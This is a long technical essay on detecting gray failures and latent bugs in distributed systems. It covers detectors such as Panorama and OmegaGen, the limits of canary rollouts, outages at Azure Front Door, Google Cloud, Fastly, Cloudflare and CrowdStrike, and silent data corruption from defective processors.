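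Panorama, the detector that Huang and colleagues presented in 2018, gathers evidence about a component from the components that depend on it. They begin with a failure of ZooKeeper, a service that many distributed systems use to coordinate their machines. A brief network problem left ZooKeeper's lead machine stuck in the middle of a write, and clients could no longer save anything. The other machines did not elect a new leader because a separate, unaffected part of the program kept sending heartbeats. *Gray Failure*, a later talk by Huang and Li (2024) about Azure's experience, shows that the stuck leader still answered the health-check command "ruok" with "imok".

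Other programs had evidence of the problem. A Cassandra database that relied on this ZooKeeper cluster recorded many timeouts, and machines that requested a copy of the leader's data received errors. But programmers usually write code that retries or closes the connection after such an error without reporting it. The habit persists in newer software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) lists swallowed errors among five classes of silent failure in a production system that runs AI agents.

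Panorama adds the missing reports using a tool that scans source code for places where one component calls another and inserts code to record whether the call succeeded. Each report identifies the caller, the component called and the task in progress. Panorama shares the reports between machines, summarises those from each observer and decides by majority, so one machine with a network problem can't cause a healthy leader to be marked as failed.

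The first version of Panorama missed a ZooKeeper failure that a queue had hidden. Corrupted data had made a thread run out of memory and exit, but the thread that supplied it with requests could keep adding them to a queue with room for more than two billion. Each handover counted as a success although nothing was processing the requests. Panorama now marks such a handover as pending until there is evidence that the work is complete, and treats a buildup of pending requests as a sign of failure. Any success rate has the same weakness if the service records success when it accepts a request rather than when it finishes the work.

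Panorama detected all 15 gray failures reproduced from real incidents, each within seven seconds. The existing detectors in the comparison caught only one, after 86 seconds. The instructions Panorama added to the monitored systems slowed them by less than 3%. In a 25-hour run without injected faults, 705 of about 797,000 verdicts were wrong, all of them in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. However, when many machines were overloaded at once, majority voting on their reports wrongly marked a healthy leader as unhealthy.

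### Watchdogs and probes

Clients can't report a fault they have not yet experienced. In one failure, the HBase database kept serving requests but stopped trimming its logs, which grew enormous. Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen to detect such faults from inside the program.

OmegaGen analyses a program's source code and generates a watchdog for it. It finds the code that runs continuously, then selects the operations in it that are most likely to fail because of their surroundings, such as writing to a disk, using the network or waiting for another thread. It turns these into small checkers that repeat the operations with recent data from the main program. In the developers' tests, the checkers ran every second alongside the main program and raised an alarm if an operation returned an error, took more than four seconds or became much slower than usual. For the stuck ZooKeeper leader, OmegaGen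 generated a checker that repeated the blocked write and detected the failure in about four seconds.

A checker that repeats real operations could do damage, so it works on copies of the data and writes to test files. When the developers turned these precautions off, some saved data became corrupted and some systems crashed.

Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real partial failures and compared OmegaGen with four other kinds of detector, which they wrote themselves:

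| Method | Failures detected, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| OmegaGen's watchdogs | 20 |
| Monitoring of logs and performance metrics | 11 |
| Monitoring of memory, disk and threads | 9 |
| Reports from clients, modelled on Panorama | 7 |
| Probes with artificial requests | 3 |

These results depend heavily on which failures are tested. Reports from clients caught every failure in Panorama's own evaluation but fewer than a third here, where many faults were internal. Monitoring of logs and metrics caught both failures that OmegaGen missed, so the methods complement each other. But the monitoring also raised false alarms in 3% to 10% of its checks on ZooKeeper.

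The watchdogs reduced throughput by 5% to 7% and increased average latency by 9% to 12%. Under heavy load or injected errors, they raised false alarms in up to about 1% of checks, and in at most 0.07% once a second test had to confirm each alarm. At one check a second, 0.07% is about 60 false alarms a day. OmegaGen is also largely ineffective against silent errors, because it can check that a write finished but not that the value written was correct.

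Probes are simpler, because they need no access to the program's code. An operator sends an artificial request and measures the reply, as Azure does when it tests the connections between its servers. A probe detects a fault only if it uses the broken part of the system, which explains the poor result in the table. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) describes more thorough probes that create, write, read and delete files, so they perform every storage operation that a client's request might need.

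That coverage requires more traffic, and frequent probes can add load to a system that is already degraded. *Hybrid Monitoring for Early Fault Detection in Cloud-Native 5G Systems* (2026) reports that active probes in a mobile-network test system detected latency faults within two to ten seconds. But the number of probes grows with the square of the number of machines. A hundred machines have 9,900 connections to test if each direction counts separately, and a thousand have 999,000. The researchers also tuned the alarm thresholds on early runs of their own system, and another installation would probably need different ones.

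Trends across many machines can reveal slow faults when data from any single machine is inconclusive. A memory leak is hard to identify on one machine because a heavy workload can also raise memory use. Azure's leak detector, RESIN, groups the machines that run a given component by how much memory the component uses, and tracks the size of each group. If the number of machines in a group rises more than three standard deviations above its average, the component is probably leaking. Huang and Li report that reboots due to low memory fell by a factor of 41, though other improvements at Azure may have contributed.

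### What a health gate misses

A health gate that checks only the observer's signals can't stop a gray failure, however long it runs. Suppose a release breaks the network driver on 10 of the canary's 100 virtual machines, and the gate relies on heartbeats. All 100 canary machines still send heartbeats, as do all 100 in the control group, so the measured difference is zero. Collecting more data only makes that estimate more precise.

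The gate needs at least one signal that follows the same path as the user's request. For the virtual machines, this could be their internal traffic counters or the success rate recorded by customers' own programs. The operator also has to split the signal by software version and by customer. Azure now lets customers report problems through a dedicated interface and correlates the reports with recent changes so it can stop a bad rollout, but if the bake time is two hours, a report that arrives the next morning is too late.

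Azure can't always obtain this evidence, because security and compliance rules limit what it may collect inside customers' machines and some measurements use too many resources. Huang and Li describe how Azure instead estimates the effect on customers from events it can measure on the host, such as a network freeze during an update.

The gate can also count failures over too small an area. Azure's older watchdogs stopped a rollout when the number of failed machines in a cluster passed a limit. With a limit of five, a release could break three machines in each of 200 clusters, 600 in all, without being stopped. Low traffic and permissive alarm thresholds can also delay detection, as they did for the operational failures in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents in services that run AI models. The study attributes about 4% of the incidents to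 these failures, which often coincided with rollouts or gaps in alerting.

A fail-slow disk can also distort the comparison, making a good release look bad if the disk is in the canary, or a slow release look acceptable if the disk is in the control group. Repeating the comparison with the release on different machines would show whether the disk or the release caused the result, but would lengthen the rollout.

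## Latent bugs that pass every rollout stage

A latent bug is a defect in deployed software that has no effect until a particular input, state or delay activates it. If nothing activates it during the rollout, it harms no users, so even a health gate that measures exactly what they experience has nothing to detect.

On 29 October 2025, a latent bug brought down Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that receives internet traffic for many companies' websites and for some of Microsoft's own products. The settings that activated the bug had passed the health checks at every stage of their rollout.

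### How Azure Front Door crashed after a successful rollout

Azure Front Door has servers at more than 210 sites worldwide. Thousands of customers share them, so one customer's faulty settings can disrupt everyone else's traffic. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe the service as two parts. The control plane accepts a customer's change, such as a new rule for routing traffic, and translates it into metadata in an internal format. The data plane consists of the servers that handle the traffic and apply the metadata.

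Microsoft releases different kinds of changes at different speeds. A new software version takes two to three weeks to reach every site. Shared security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, goes out daily with a bake time of more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings reached the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, which is normal for the industry. They still passed through a pre-canary stage, a canary stage and a series of growing waves. At each stage, server errors and latency had to stay within strict limits, and the system also rechecked the previous stage.

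The trouble on 29 October began when two different versions of the control plane processed a sequence of changes to customer settings, which together produced metadata that was incompatible with the data plane. In an independent analysis, *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, Mishra adds that the versions were weeks apart and had updated the same customer profiles. A control-plane release that takes two to three weeks keeps old and new versions in service together for that long. A slow rollout therefore also allows more time for mixed sequences like this one, which a test of either version alone would never produce.

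Each server then processed the new settings in five steps:

1. A master process loads the settings.
2. It applies them to the worker processes, which handle customers' traffic.
3. The workers use the new settings for new requests, while requests already under way finish with the old ones.
4. The server reports success to the rollout system.
5. Later, the master process frees memory that settings no longer in use still occupy.

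The crash in step 5 came from a latent bug in Azure Front Door's reference counting, which the incompatible metadata activated. A program that uses reference counting tracks how many of its parts still use a piece of memory and frees it when the count reaches zero. If the count is wrong, the program may free memory it still needs.

By then the server had reported success. Its error rate and latency were normal, and the measurements were accurate. The gate let the rollout continue, and the same thing happened at each stage until the metadata had reached every site. The delayed cleanup then began to crash the servers.

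### The corrupted last known good snapshot

Azure Front Door saves a snapshot of its configuration after each successful rollout so it can automatically return to the last known good version. Because this rollout had succeeded, the snapshot included the bad metadata, and restoring it would have brought back the settings that caused the crash.

Any system that keeps only its latest successful version can overwrite its last good copy before a fault appears. If a rollout takes 10 minutes and a fault appears 12 minutes after the first server loads the change, the system overwrites the good copy two minutes before it needs it. A snapshot is safe only if it is older than the longest time a fault can take to appear, which nobody knows in advance. Keeping several old versions helps, but someone still has to work out how far back to go.

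The outage lasted 8 hours and 24 minutes, from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from Cambrionix, an affected customer. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* reports that Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30 and started restoring a "last known good" configuration at 17:40. The newest snapshot contained the fault, so this was presumably an older or repaired copy. Microsoft has since built a tool that restores any earlier snapshot with one click.

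Restoring good settings did not bring the servers back quickly. When the master process crashed, it took down all the workers on the same server. A server normally recovers from such a crash in about an hour, using a local cache of settings already translated into a form the workers can load. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up, *Azure Front Door*, that a defect in the recovery process had invalidated this cache. The servers had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours. The defect was a second latent bug, which the first one activated. Recovery code seldom runs, so a defect there can easily go unnoticed until an emergency.

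Microsoft first blamed a software defect that had let the change bypass the safety checks, according to a preliminary review quoted by InfoQ. In the December account, the change went through the checks and passed them. If the first version were right, repairing the checks would be enough. The later version is more detailed and fits the repairs Microsoft made, most of which concern what happens on the server before it reports success.

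### The outage three weeks earlier

Azure Front Door had also failed on 9 October, although that time the gate had worked. On 7 October a customer's change triggered a defect in the control plane, which again produced incompatible metadata. The metadata crashed servers in step 1 while the master process was loading it, before they could report success. The protection system detected the failure and blocked the rollout.

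The blocked metadata was still stuck in the system, and on 9 October engineers removed it by hand. Their cleanup bypassed the protection system, and the metadata spread beyond the canary sites. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the cleanup began at 07:30 UTC, customers were first affected at 07:50 and the impact peaked at 09:15. Availability fell mainly in Europe (by about 6%) and Africa (by about 16%), and Microsoft later said that about 26% of sites were affected.

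Of the five conditions for a canary to stop a fault, only the last failed on 9 October, because the operator did not act on the warning. On 29 October the second failed, because the fault did not become active in time. Microsoft now sends cleanups through the same stages and health checks as any other change, but that rule would not have helped on 29 October because nobody bypassed the stages or checks.

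### Making the fault appear sooner

The most direct fix was to make the server process settings synchronously, so that it finishes all the processing before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues write that any data-plane fault caused by incompatible metadata can now be detected within 10 seconds at every stage. Operators can either wait longer for slow faults to appear or change the software so that they appear sooner. Changing the software, where possible, requires much less waiting, since a 10-second wait can then catch a fault that a 10-minute rollout missed.

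Microsoft also added a process called the Food Taster to every server. The name refers to the servants who tried a ruler's food first. The process runs in isolation, handles no customer traffic, and loads each new configuration before the master process does. The master process and the workers load it only if the Food Taster reports "Config OK". If the Food Taster crashes, customer traffic continues on the old settings.

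In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave the Food Taster deliberately faulty settings. It crashed as expected, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. The drill shows that the mechanism can catch a fault that crashes the process on loading. Since the Food Taster receives no requests, it would presumably miss a bug that only a particular request activates. It could also miss one that takes hours to develop.

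Other repairs limit the damage when a bad configuration gets through. The workers now keep serving traffic on the last known good settings if the master process crashes. Microsoft moved its most critical services to a separate fleet that runs a day-old configuration, so a fault that emerges within a day should appear on the main fleet first. It also planned to have servers load an inactive customer's settings only when a request for that customer arrives. A faulty setting might then stay dormant longer, but Tiwari and colleagues expect it to affect only one worker process.

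Microsoft also planned to look for such combinations before release, using tests that span several control-plane versions and automated tests that feed the data plane many invalid or unexpected configurations.

### What slower propagation costs

Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake time between them, so a change to a customer's settings took about 45 minutes to reach every site instead of 5 to 10.

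Waiting longer between stages can limit how many servers a fault reaches. Suppose a rollout puts a change on 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and finally all of the servers, and a fault in the change crashes each server 12 minutes after it loads. If the stages begin two minutes apart, every server has the change after eight minutes, and the whole network is on course to crash. If they begin nine minutes apart, only 1% of the servers have the change when the first crash occurs. But if the fault takes an hour to appear, it affects every server under both schedules, and the slower one only delays the outage.

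This protection helps only against rare faults with the right delay, but it slows every change. Azure Front Door treats each change as a global operation and makes later ones wait until it is complete. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, a single change takes up to 45 minutes and two in a row take about 90. A customer who notices a mistake just after submitting it may wait an hour and a half for the correction to reach every site. The same delay applies to firewall rules, so a company under attack could wait up to 45 minutes for its defence to take full effect.

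Slower propagation also delays purges, which delete outdated copies of the web pages that Azure Front Door keeps near users. According to a later edition of Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, each purge takes up to about 20 minutes and can cover at most 100 addresses, and the next batch can't start until it finishes. Purging 256 addresses therefore takes three batches, or up to about an hour.

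In February 2026 one customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether to switch to a competitor. Venkatesan S (2026), a moderator, replied that purges still took 20 to 45 minutes because of the added safety measures, and that Microsoft had no official date for restoring the old speed. He said the delays could cause "not found" errors while customers were releasing new versions of their sites, and suggested putting a version code in each file's address so that a new file does not need a purge.

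Propagation delay can also cause faults. The engineer Adam Wyatt ran an old and a new version of a website side by side and switched traffic from one to the other. The network's cache ended up with bad content, which Wyatt's *A blue/green race condition in Azure Front Door* attributes to edge locations applying the new route at different times. Propagation took 20 to 45 minutes. A five-minute rollout has the same weakness, but for a much shorter time.

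Microsoft treated the 45 minutes as temporary and cut the time to about 20 minutes by March 2026, after the Food Taster and the other data-plane repairs were in place. A more recent edition of the same FAQ, for Microsoft's cloud in China, gives up to 15 minutes for a change and 10 for a purge. The long waits had partly made up for the lack of a quicker way to detect a bad configuration, so Microsoft could shorten them once it had one.

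### Later data reaches code that never ran

In the Front Door outage, the event that activated the bug was part of the rollout. An event long after the rollout is over can also activate a latent bug.

Google's cloud uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request has permission and stays within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code ran only if a policy of the right kind existed, and none did during the rollout. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata republished as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains that the failing code therefore never ran. The clean rollout was no evidence that the new check worked.

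Fourteen days later, on 12 June, somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. Google copies these policies around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. Service Control in every region read the blank fields, tried to use a value that did not exist and crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used the new feature's emergency switch to turn it off everywhere. Most regions recovered, but in some of the largest, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the policies. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google didn't publish its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the systems that had failed.

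The code had no feature flag, a switch that lets an operator install new code everywhere but activate it gradually. Google's report states that with a flag, staging would have caught the bug, but that assumes somebody would have tested a policy that triggered it. Even without such a test, Google could have used a flag to activate the check in only one region by 12 June, and the blank fields could then have crashed only that region. Google also promised to copy such data around the world gradually, with time to detect problems.

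A compiler bug in the software that serves Anthropic's Claude models likewise stayed hidden until a later code change exposed it.

### A customer chooses a valid setting

Fastly, like Azure Front Door, delivers websites from servers around the world. On 12 May 2021 it began deploying software with a bug that only a particular customer configuration could trigger, under specific circumstances. On 8 June a customer submitted such a configuration, and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors. The configuration was valid, as Fastly's executive vice president Nick Rockwell stresses in *Summary of June 8 outage*, so checking customers' input for mistakes would not have prevented the outage.

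Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute, but engineers took another 39 minutes to identify the configuration. The software containing the bug was almost four weeks old, so it had no recent release that pointed to the cause. The network recovered quickly after engineers disabled the configuration, and 95% of it was working normally 49 minutes after the outage began. Fastly began deploying a permanent fix that evening.

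A test team cannot easily anticipate a trigger like this. A service with only 30 independent on/off settings has 2³⁰ possible combinations, or more than a billion. Customers try far more of these than the team can, and they keep trying new ones after the rollout has ended.

### A generated file exceeds a built-in limit

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request to a customer's website comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists which features of a request to consider. A database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network at once because bot operators change their methods quickly.

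Cloudflare's traffic software read a file that could contain at most 200 features. The file normally had about 60, so the limit had never mattered. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed who could see certain tables in its database. The query that built the file did not specify which database to use, so it began returning duplicate rows from a second one. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file grew to more than 200 features. One extra copy of each row would have given only about 120, so the query must have returned some rows more than twice. The newer version of the traffic software exceeded its limit, crashed and returned errors to users.

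The older version of the software gave every request a bot score of zero without returning errors, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors. A gate that counted only errors would have stopped the file on the newer version but approved it on the older one.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the cause harder to find. At first, only some of the database machines had the change. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on a changed machine and a good file if it ran on an unchanged one, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern and a coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, led the engineers to suspect an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

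Cloudflare rolled out the database change in stages, but the file it affected was not released that way. The company has since committed to checking the files it generates as strictly as those users submit.

Before its outage of 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon security program in stages, but sent updates to the program's threat-detection data to all customers' machines at once. That day, one such update made the program read a 21st value from a list of 20. The defect had been in the program for months, but no earlier update had activated it. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not start up to receive a correction, so people had to repair them one by one.

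### Heavy load exposes a slow operation

Some defects matter only when a system is busy. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 30 September 2026 that affected gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure. An earlier change had made the gateways' control plane slower to process configuration requests. A temporary restriction had also paused operating system updates for many gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period. The gateways restarted and requested their configurations, and the control plane could not keep up.

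Azure is supposed to update redundant gateways one at a time. But it marked a restarted gateway as healthy before the gateway had recovered its configuration and routes, then restarted the other one. Some customers lost their connection because neither gateway was working. As on 29 October, the signal that let the update continue came too early. Microsoft expects to finish strengthening this health check by March 2027.

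Here the last known good configuration helped. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded their locally stored copies, which restored the connections. The copies were sound because the fault was in how configurations were delivered, not in their content. Microsoft's engineers took more than three hours to identify the change that had slowed the control plane, then rolled it back to end the wider outage.

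A surge in requests on the previous day shows how hard it can be to find the responsible release even when the delay is short. In Azure's Sweden Central region, a deployment cleared an internal service's caches at a busy time, and requests to another service rose to about 20 times their normal level. Customers of Azure's AI services began to see failures 25 minutes after the deployment started. Engineers reviewed recent deployments of the AI service, but the responsible one belonged to a different service. They identified it about half an hour after restoring the AI services.

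### Which outages a longer bake time would have caught

Whether a delay helps against a latent bug depends on which change the operator delays. Most of these outages required both a defect in the code and a trigger that activated it, and the two often arrived separately.

| Outage | Delay from code release to activation | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Not published | No, the gate had already blocked the metadata |
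| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Not published | Yes, if the first stage had lasted until the cleanup ran |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 14 days | For the code, only beyond 14 days; for the policy, a short wait |
| Fastly, June 2021 | 27 days | For the code, only beyond 27 days; for the setting, a short wait |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Not published | For the file, a short wait |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Months | For the data update, a short wait |
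| Azure gateways, September 2026 | Not published | Probably not, without a test under heavy load |

The case for a longer wait is strongest for Azure Front Door on 29 October, where loading the settings automatically led to the crash. According to Mishra, the pre-canary stage reported positive results about six minutes after the deployment began, before the cleanup had run. A somewhat longer first stage would probably have caught the crash. But it might not have been reliable, because a server keeps old settings in memory until the last request using them finishes, so one long download could delay the cleanup. Synchronous processing removes that uncertainty.

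A slower rollout would have been a poor defence against the Google and Fastly bugs. AWS's sample pipeline, which takes four or five business days, would have released both bugs worldwide well before anything triggered them. If a customer chose a setting like the one at Fastly once every 27 days on average, the chance of that happening during a five-day rollout would be only about 17%. Holding every release for a month would also delay security fixes and leave more versions running side by side, which is how the incompatible metadata at Azure Front Door arose.

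Staging the policy, setting or file would have taken much less time, since each caused failures almost as soon as the servers used it. A few minutes on a few servers would have been enough, provided those servers handled the relevant traffic and the gate measured the right signal. But these are the changes people most want to make quickly. Cloudflare produced a new bot file every five minutes, so a ten-minute test would have left two newer files waiting by the time the first passed.

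## Silent data corruption from faulty processors

A defective processor may return a wrong result without crashing or raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The defect affects only the machine the processor is in, whereas a software bug behaves the same way on every machine that runs the same code with the same data.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how the company, then called Facebook, found such a processor after rows went missing from a database. The company compresses files that nobody is reading and decompresses them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size, which involved raising a number to a power. On one core of one machine, the software computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156. It therefore treated the file as empty and skipped it, and the database that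 needed the file's contents was left with missing rows.

The same core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly, so a test using that exponent would have passed. Zero is a valid file size and skipping an empty file is sensible, so the software produced no error code for a health gate to count. The only symptom was the missing rows, several steps away from the faulty core. Meta has said that tracing such a fault can take months of engineering time.

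### Why a defective core gets most answers right

A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program on its own. Each core has separate circuits for different kinds of work, such as adding whole numbers or calculating with fractions. A defect in one circuit affects only the instructions that use it, so the core can still run most programs correctly.

Whether a fault appears also depends on timing. An electrical signal has to pass through a chain of transistors before the next tick of the processor's clock. If one transistor is slightly weak, the signal may arrive in time under most conditions but too late under others. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ITHICA* that such faults depend on voltage, temperature, clock frequency and the order in which signals reach the circuit. The data also matters, because different numbers send signals through different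 transistors. Designers leave a margin of voltage and speed to allow for wear, but ageing can eventually use it up, so a chip that worked correctly when it left the factory may start to produce wrong results years later.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, examined 27 faulty processors from Alibaba's cloud in detail. About half of the faulty processors they found had only one defective core. In the rest, every core was affected, though error rates sometimes differed between cores by several orders of magnitude.

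One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, and several days of tests at lower temperatures produced no errors. That temperature is within its normal working range but well above its idle temperature of about 45°C. On six of the 27 processors, error frequency rose roughly exponentially with temperature.

Heat also produced some confusing results. One core made errors only when other cores were busy. Those cores did not share the defective part, but they shared a cooling device, so their work heated the defective core. Another processor failed a test only if a more demanding test had run just before it. In a third case, errors became rarer after an update to the test software, because the new version was more efficient and produced less heat.

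An operator could easily mistake any of these for a software bug. The temperature effect also makes a canary with little traffic less useful, since the machine may stay too cool for the fault to appear.

Researchers disagree about what else triggers an error. Wang and colleagues found that failing tests used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than passing tests did. Vavelidou and colleagues studied defective servers at Google and found that frequency of use was a poor predictor and that the instructions run beforehand mattered most. Only one of the servers they analysed produced errors in tests consisting of a single instruction. The findings are partly compatible, because an instruction that runs more often also runs in more situations. But if Vavelidou and colleagues are right, a short test that repeats one instruction millions of times will miss most defects.

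### Why error-correcting memory accepts the wrong answer

Servers protect stored data with error-correcting memory, which saves a few check bits alongside each value. If a bit changes while the value is in storage, the check bits no longer match, and the memory can detect and often repair the damage.

Suppose the online shop's server adds a delivery charge of €5 to an order of €40, and a defective core produces 47. The memory receives 47, calculates the check bits for 47 and stores both. The value and its check bits will match every time a program reads them, because the value hasn't changed since the core produced it.

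Checksums on files and network messages also miss errors that occur before the software calculates them. A faulty processor can also miscalculate the checksum itself. A storage application at Alibaba often reported that customers' data did not match its checksum, and engineers spent weeks debugging before they found a processor that sometimes calculated checksums incorrectly. Those errors were visible, but if the processor had instead corrupted the data before calculating a correct checksum, every check would have passed.

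Recovering lost data can spread corruption. Many storage systems save extra information so that they can rebuild a lost block. Wang and colleagues warn that if one of the surviving blocks is corrupt, the rebuilt block will be corrupt too, and the usual method cannot detect the error.

An operator could also reject results that fall outside a plausible range. This works poorly for fractional numbers, because the errors are often tiny. Computers store such a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that gives its digits, and most of the errors Wang and colleagues recorded were in the fraction. In the common 64-bit format, 99.9% of errors changed the value by less than 0.02%, or less than a tenth of a cent on a €5 delivery charge. In 32-bit integers, however, about 40% of errors changed the value by more than 100%, so a range check would be more likely to catch an error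 if the shop stored its prices as whole cents.

### When a correct release looks guilty

Google discovered some of its defective processors when a large data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after engineers modified a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some previously rare instructions more heavily, and a few machines executed those instructions wrongly. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) calls the cores responsible "mercurial". It notes that most system software assumes processors are fail-stop, meaning that they halt when they fail, and that a small change in code can greatly change how reliable a mercurial core is.

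This is a difficult fault for a canary. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, two of which have a defect in a particular instruction. The old version of the shop's software never uses it, and the new version does. If the canary consists of 100 machines chosen at random, the probability that it includes neither defective machine is about

0.99² ≈ 0.98.

So 98% of the time, the release passes its canary and then starts producing wrong answers on two machines elsewhere. Running the canary longer on the same 100 machines would not help. If the operator always uses the same canary machines, later releases will miss the two defective ones too.

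In the other 2% of cases, the canary includes a defective machine. If the wrong answers cause crashes, the gate may detect them, but the release will appear to be the cause because the crashes began when the new version arrived and stop when the operator rolls it back. Microsoft's Gandalf, which compares faults before and after an update on the same machine, would probably attribute them to the release too.

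Only one of the four combinations of software and hardware fails:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound machine** | Correct | Correct |
| **Defective machine** | Correct | Wrong |

An operator who only rolls back the release will conclude that the software is at fault. Running the new version on another machine would show that it works there. Without that test, engineers may spend weeks looking for a bug in correct code while the defective processor stays in service, where it can cause errors in the next release that uses the same instruction.

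The faulty core may also be on a machine that serves both the canary and the control group, such as a shared database server. If it gives both groups wrong answers at the same rate, the comparison shows no difference.

### How common faulty processors are

Published rates are hard to compare because companies count different things. Wang and colleagues quote the figures from Google's paper and Meta's 2021 account. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* gives a later figure from Meta.

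| Operator | What it counted | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Mercurial cores | A few per several thousand machines |
| Meta | Defective processors | Hundreds in hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Meta | Defective silicon devices | About 1 in 1,000 devices |
| Alibaba | Faulty processors confirmed by the manufacturer | 3.61 in 10,000 processors |

The rate of mercurial cores looks very different when counted per machine than per core. In a fleet of 3,000 machines with 64 cores each, three mercurial cores in different machines would affect one machine in 1,000 but only one core in 64,000.

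Alibaba's figure is the most precise. It comes from tests on more than a million processors over 32 months:

| When the test took place | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| After reinstalling the system, before going into service | 2.306 |
| In regular tests during service | 0.348 |
| **Total** | **3.61** |

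About 90% of the faulty processors therefore failed a test before going into service. Most of these failed only after the reinstallation, but many processors had probably never taken the two earlier tests, because the study included processors deployed since 2017 and the tests began in 2021. The late failures therefore don't necessarily mean that the earlier tests were weak.

The total is probably an underestimate, because Alibaba also found faulty processors that the test programs could not detect, and some customers' services still suffered corruption. Rates varied more than a hundredfold between processor designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs were no better. An operator can't safely assume the average applies to its own machines.

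For a canary, the number of faulty processors still in service matters more than the total. A canary of 1,000 processors would have about a 30% chance of including at least one faulty processor at Alibaba's overall rate, but only about a 3.4% chance at the rate found in regular tests during service. Even if the canary included one, the release would have to use the defective part of the processor to expose the fault.

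Chip manufacturers aim for much lower rates. Computer Architecture Today gives their target as 100 defective parts per million for commercial chips and close to zero for chips used in cars. One in 1,000 is ten times the commercial target, and Alibaba's rate is three to four times the target. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that defective chips of every type used in data centres escape manufacturing tests at least ten times more often than the industry intends. It calls for better ways to diagnose a chip directly from the failure it caused, which could show why so many defective chips pass the tests.

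Faulty chips pass testing partly because a manufacturer can afford to test each one only briefly, while the same chip may then spend years running programs that no test resembled. In 2026 Vavelidou and colleagues still used an estimate from earlier reports that about one device in 1,000 is faulty.

### Testing processors in service

Meta has run its own tests since 2019, using two systems. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of service, for example during maintenance, and Ripple runs short tests alongside the machines' normal work.

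Tests on out-of-service machines can be long and demanding, but they have to wait until a machine is free. Ripple can test machines much sooner, but its tests must be short enough not to slow down the work running beside them. They can also leave behind settings that affect that work, as Meta (2022) acknowledges.

The Cyber Post reports that Ripple's tests took about a thousandth as long as the offline tests and found 70% of the known corruptions within 15 days. The offline tests took six months to find the same corruptions but also found others that Ripple missed. Meta therefore recommends using both. Meta (2025) reports that by 2025 Fleetscanner covered all the company's machines every 45 to 60 days and Ripple covered them within days.

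A faulty processor can corrupt a lot of data between tests. Alibaba tests its processors every three months, so one that becomes faulty at a random time and is caught by the next test will have run for about 45 days on average while faulty. One faulty processor at Alibaba caused 26 reports of invalid data in about four and a half hours. At that rate, it would cause more than 6,000 in 45 days.

More frequent tests would shorten this period but take time away from customers' work. At Alibaba, each round took more than ten and a half hours per processor, or about 0.5% of the three months between rounds. Much of that time was probably wasted, because in one environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault.

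Wang and colleagues designed Farron, a system that warms up the processor and then gives more time to test programs that have found faults before. A round of testing took about an hour and found a larger share of the known errors on the six processors evaluated. But those processors were already known to be faulty, and a method that favours previously successful tests could be slow to find a new kind of defect.

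To prevent errors that appear only at high temperatures, Farron briefly reduces a processor's work when the processor gets hotter than usual. In simulated workloads, these reductions prevented the errors and took less than a second per hour on average.

Meta's Hardware Sentinel analyses the exceptions that programs raise and looks for cores responsible for unusually many, instead of running tests. Meta reports that it outperformed testing-based methods by 41%. Because it relies on defects causing exceptions, it would presumably miss a core that only ever returned slightly wrong prices.

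### Running an instruction twice on the same core

A conventional test needs a way to check its result. It might compare the result with one from a sound machine, or encrypt a message and check that decrypting it restores the original. The second method would miss a core whose errors in encryption and decryption cancelled out. Most real programs have no built-in check, so operators can't easily use them as tests.

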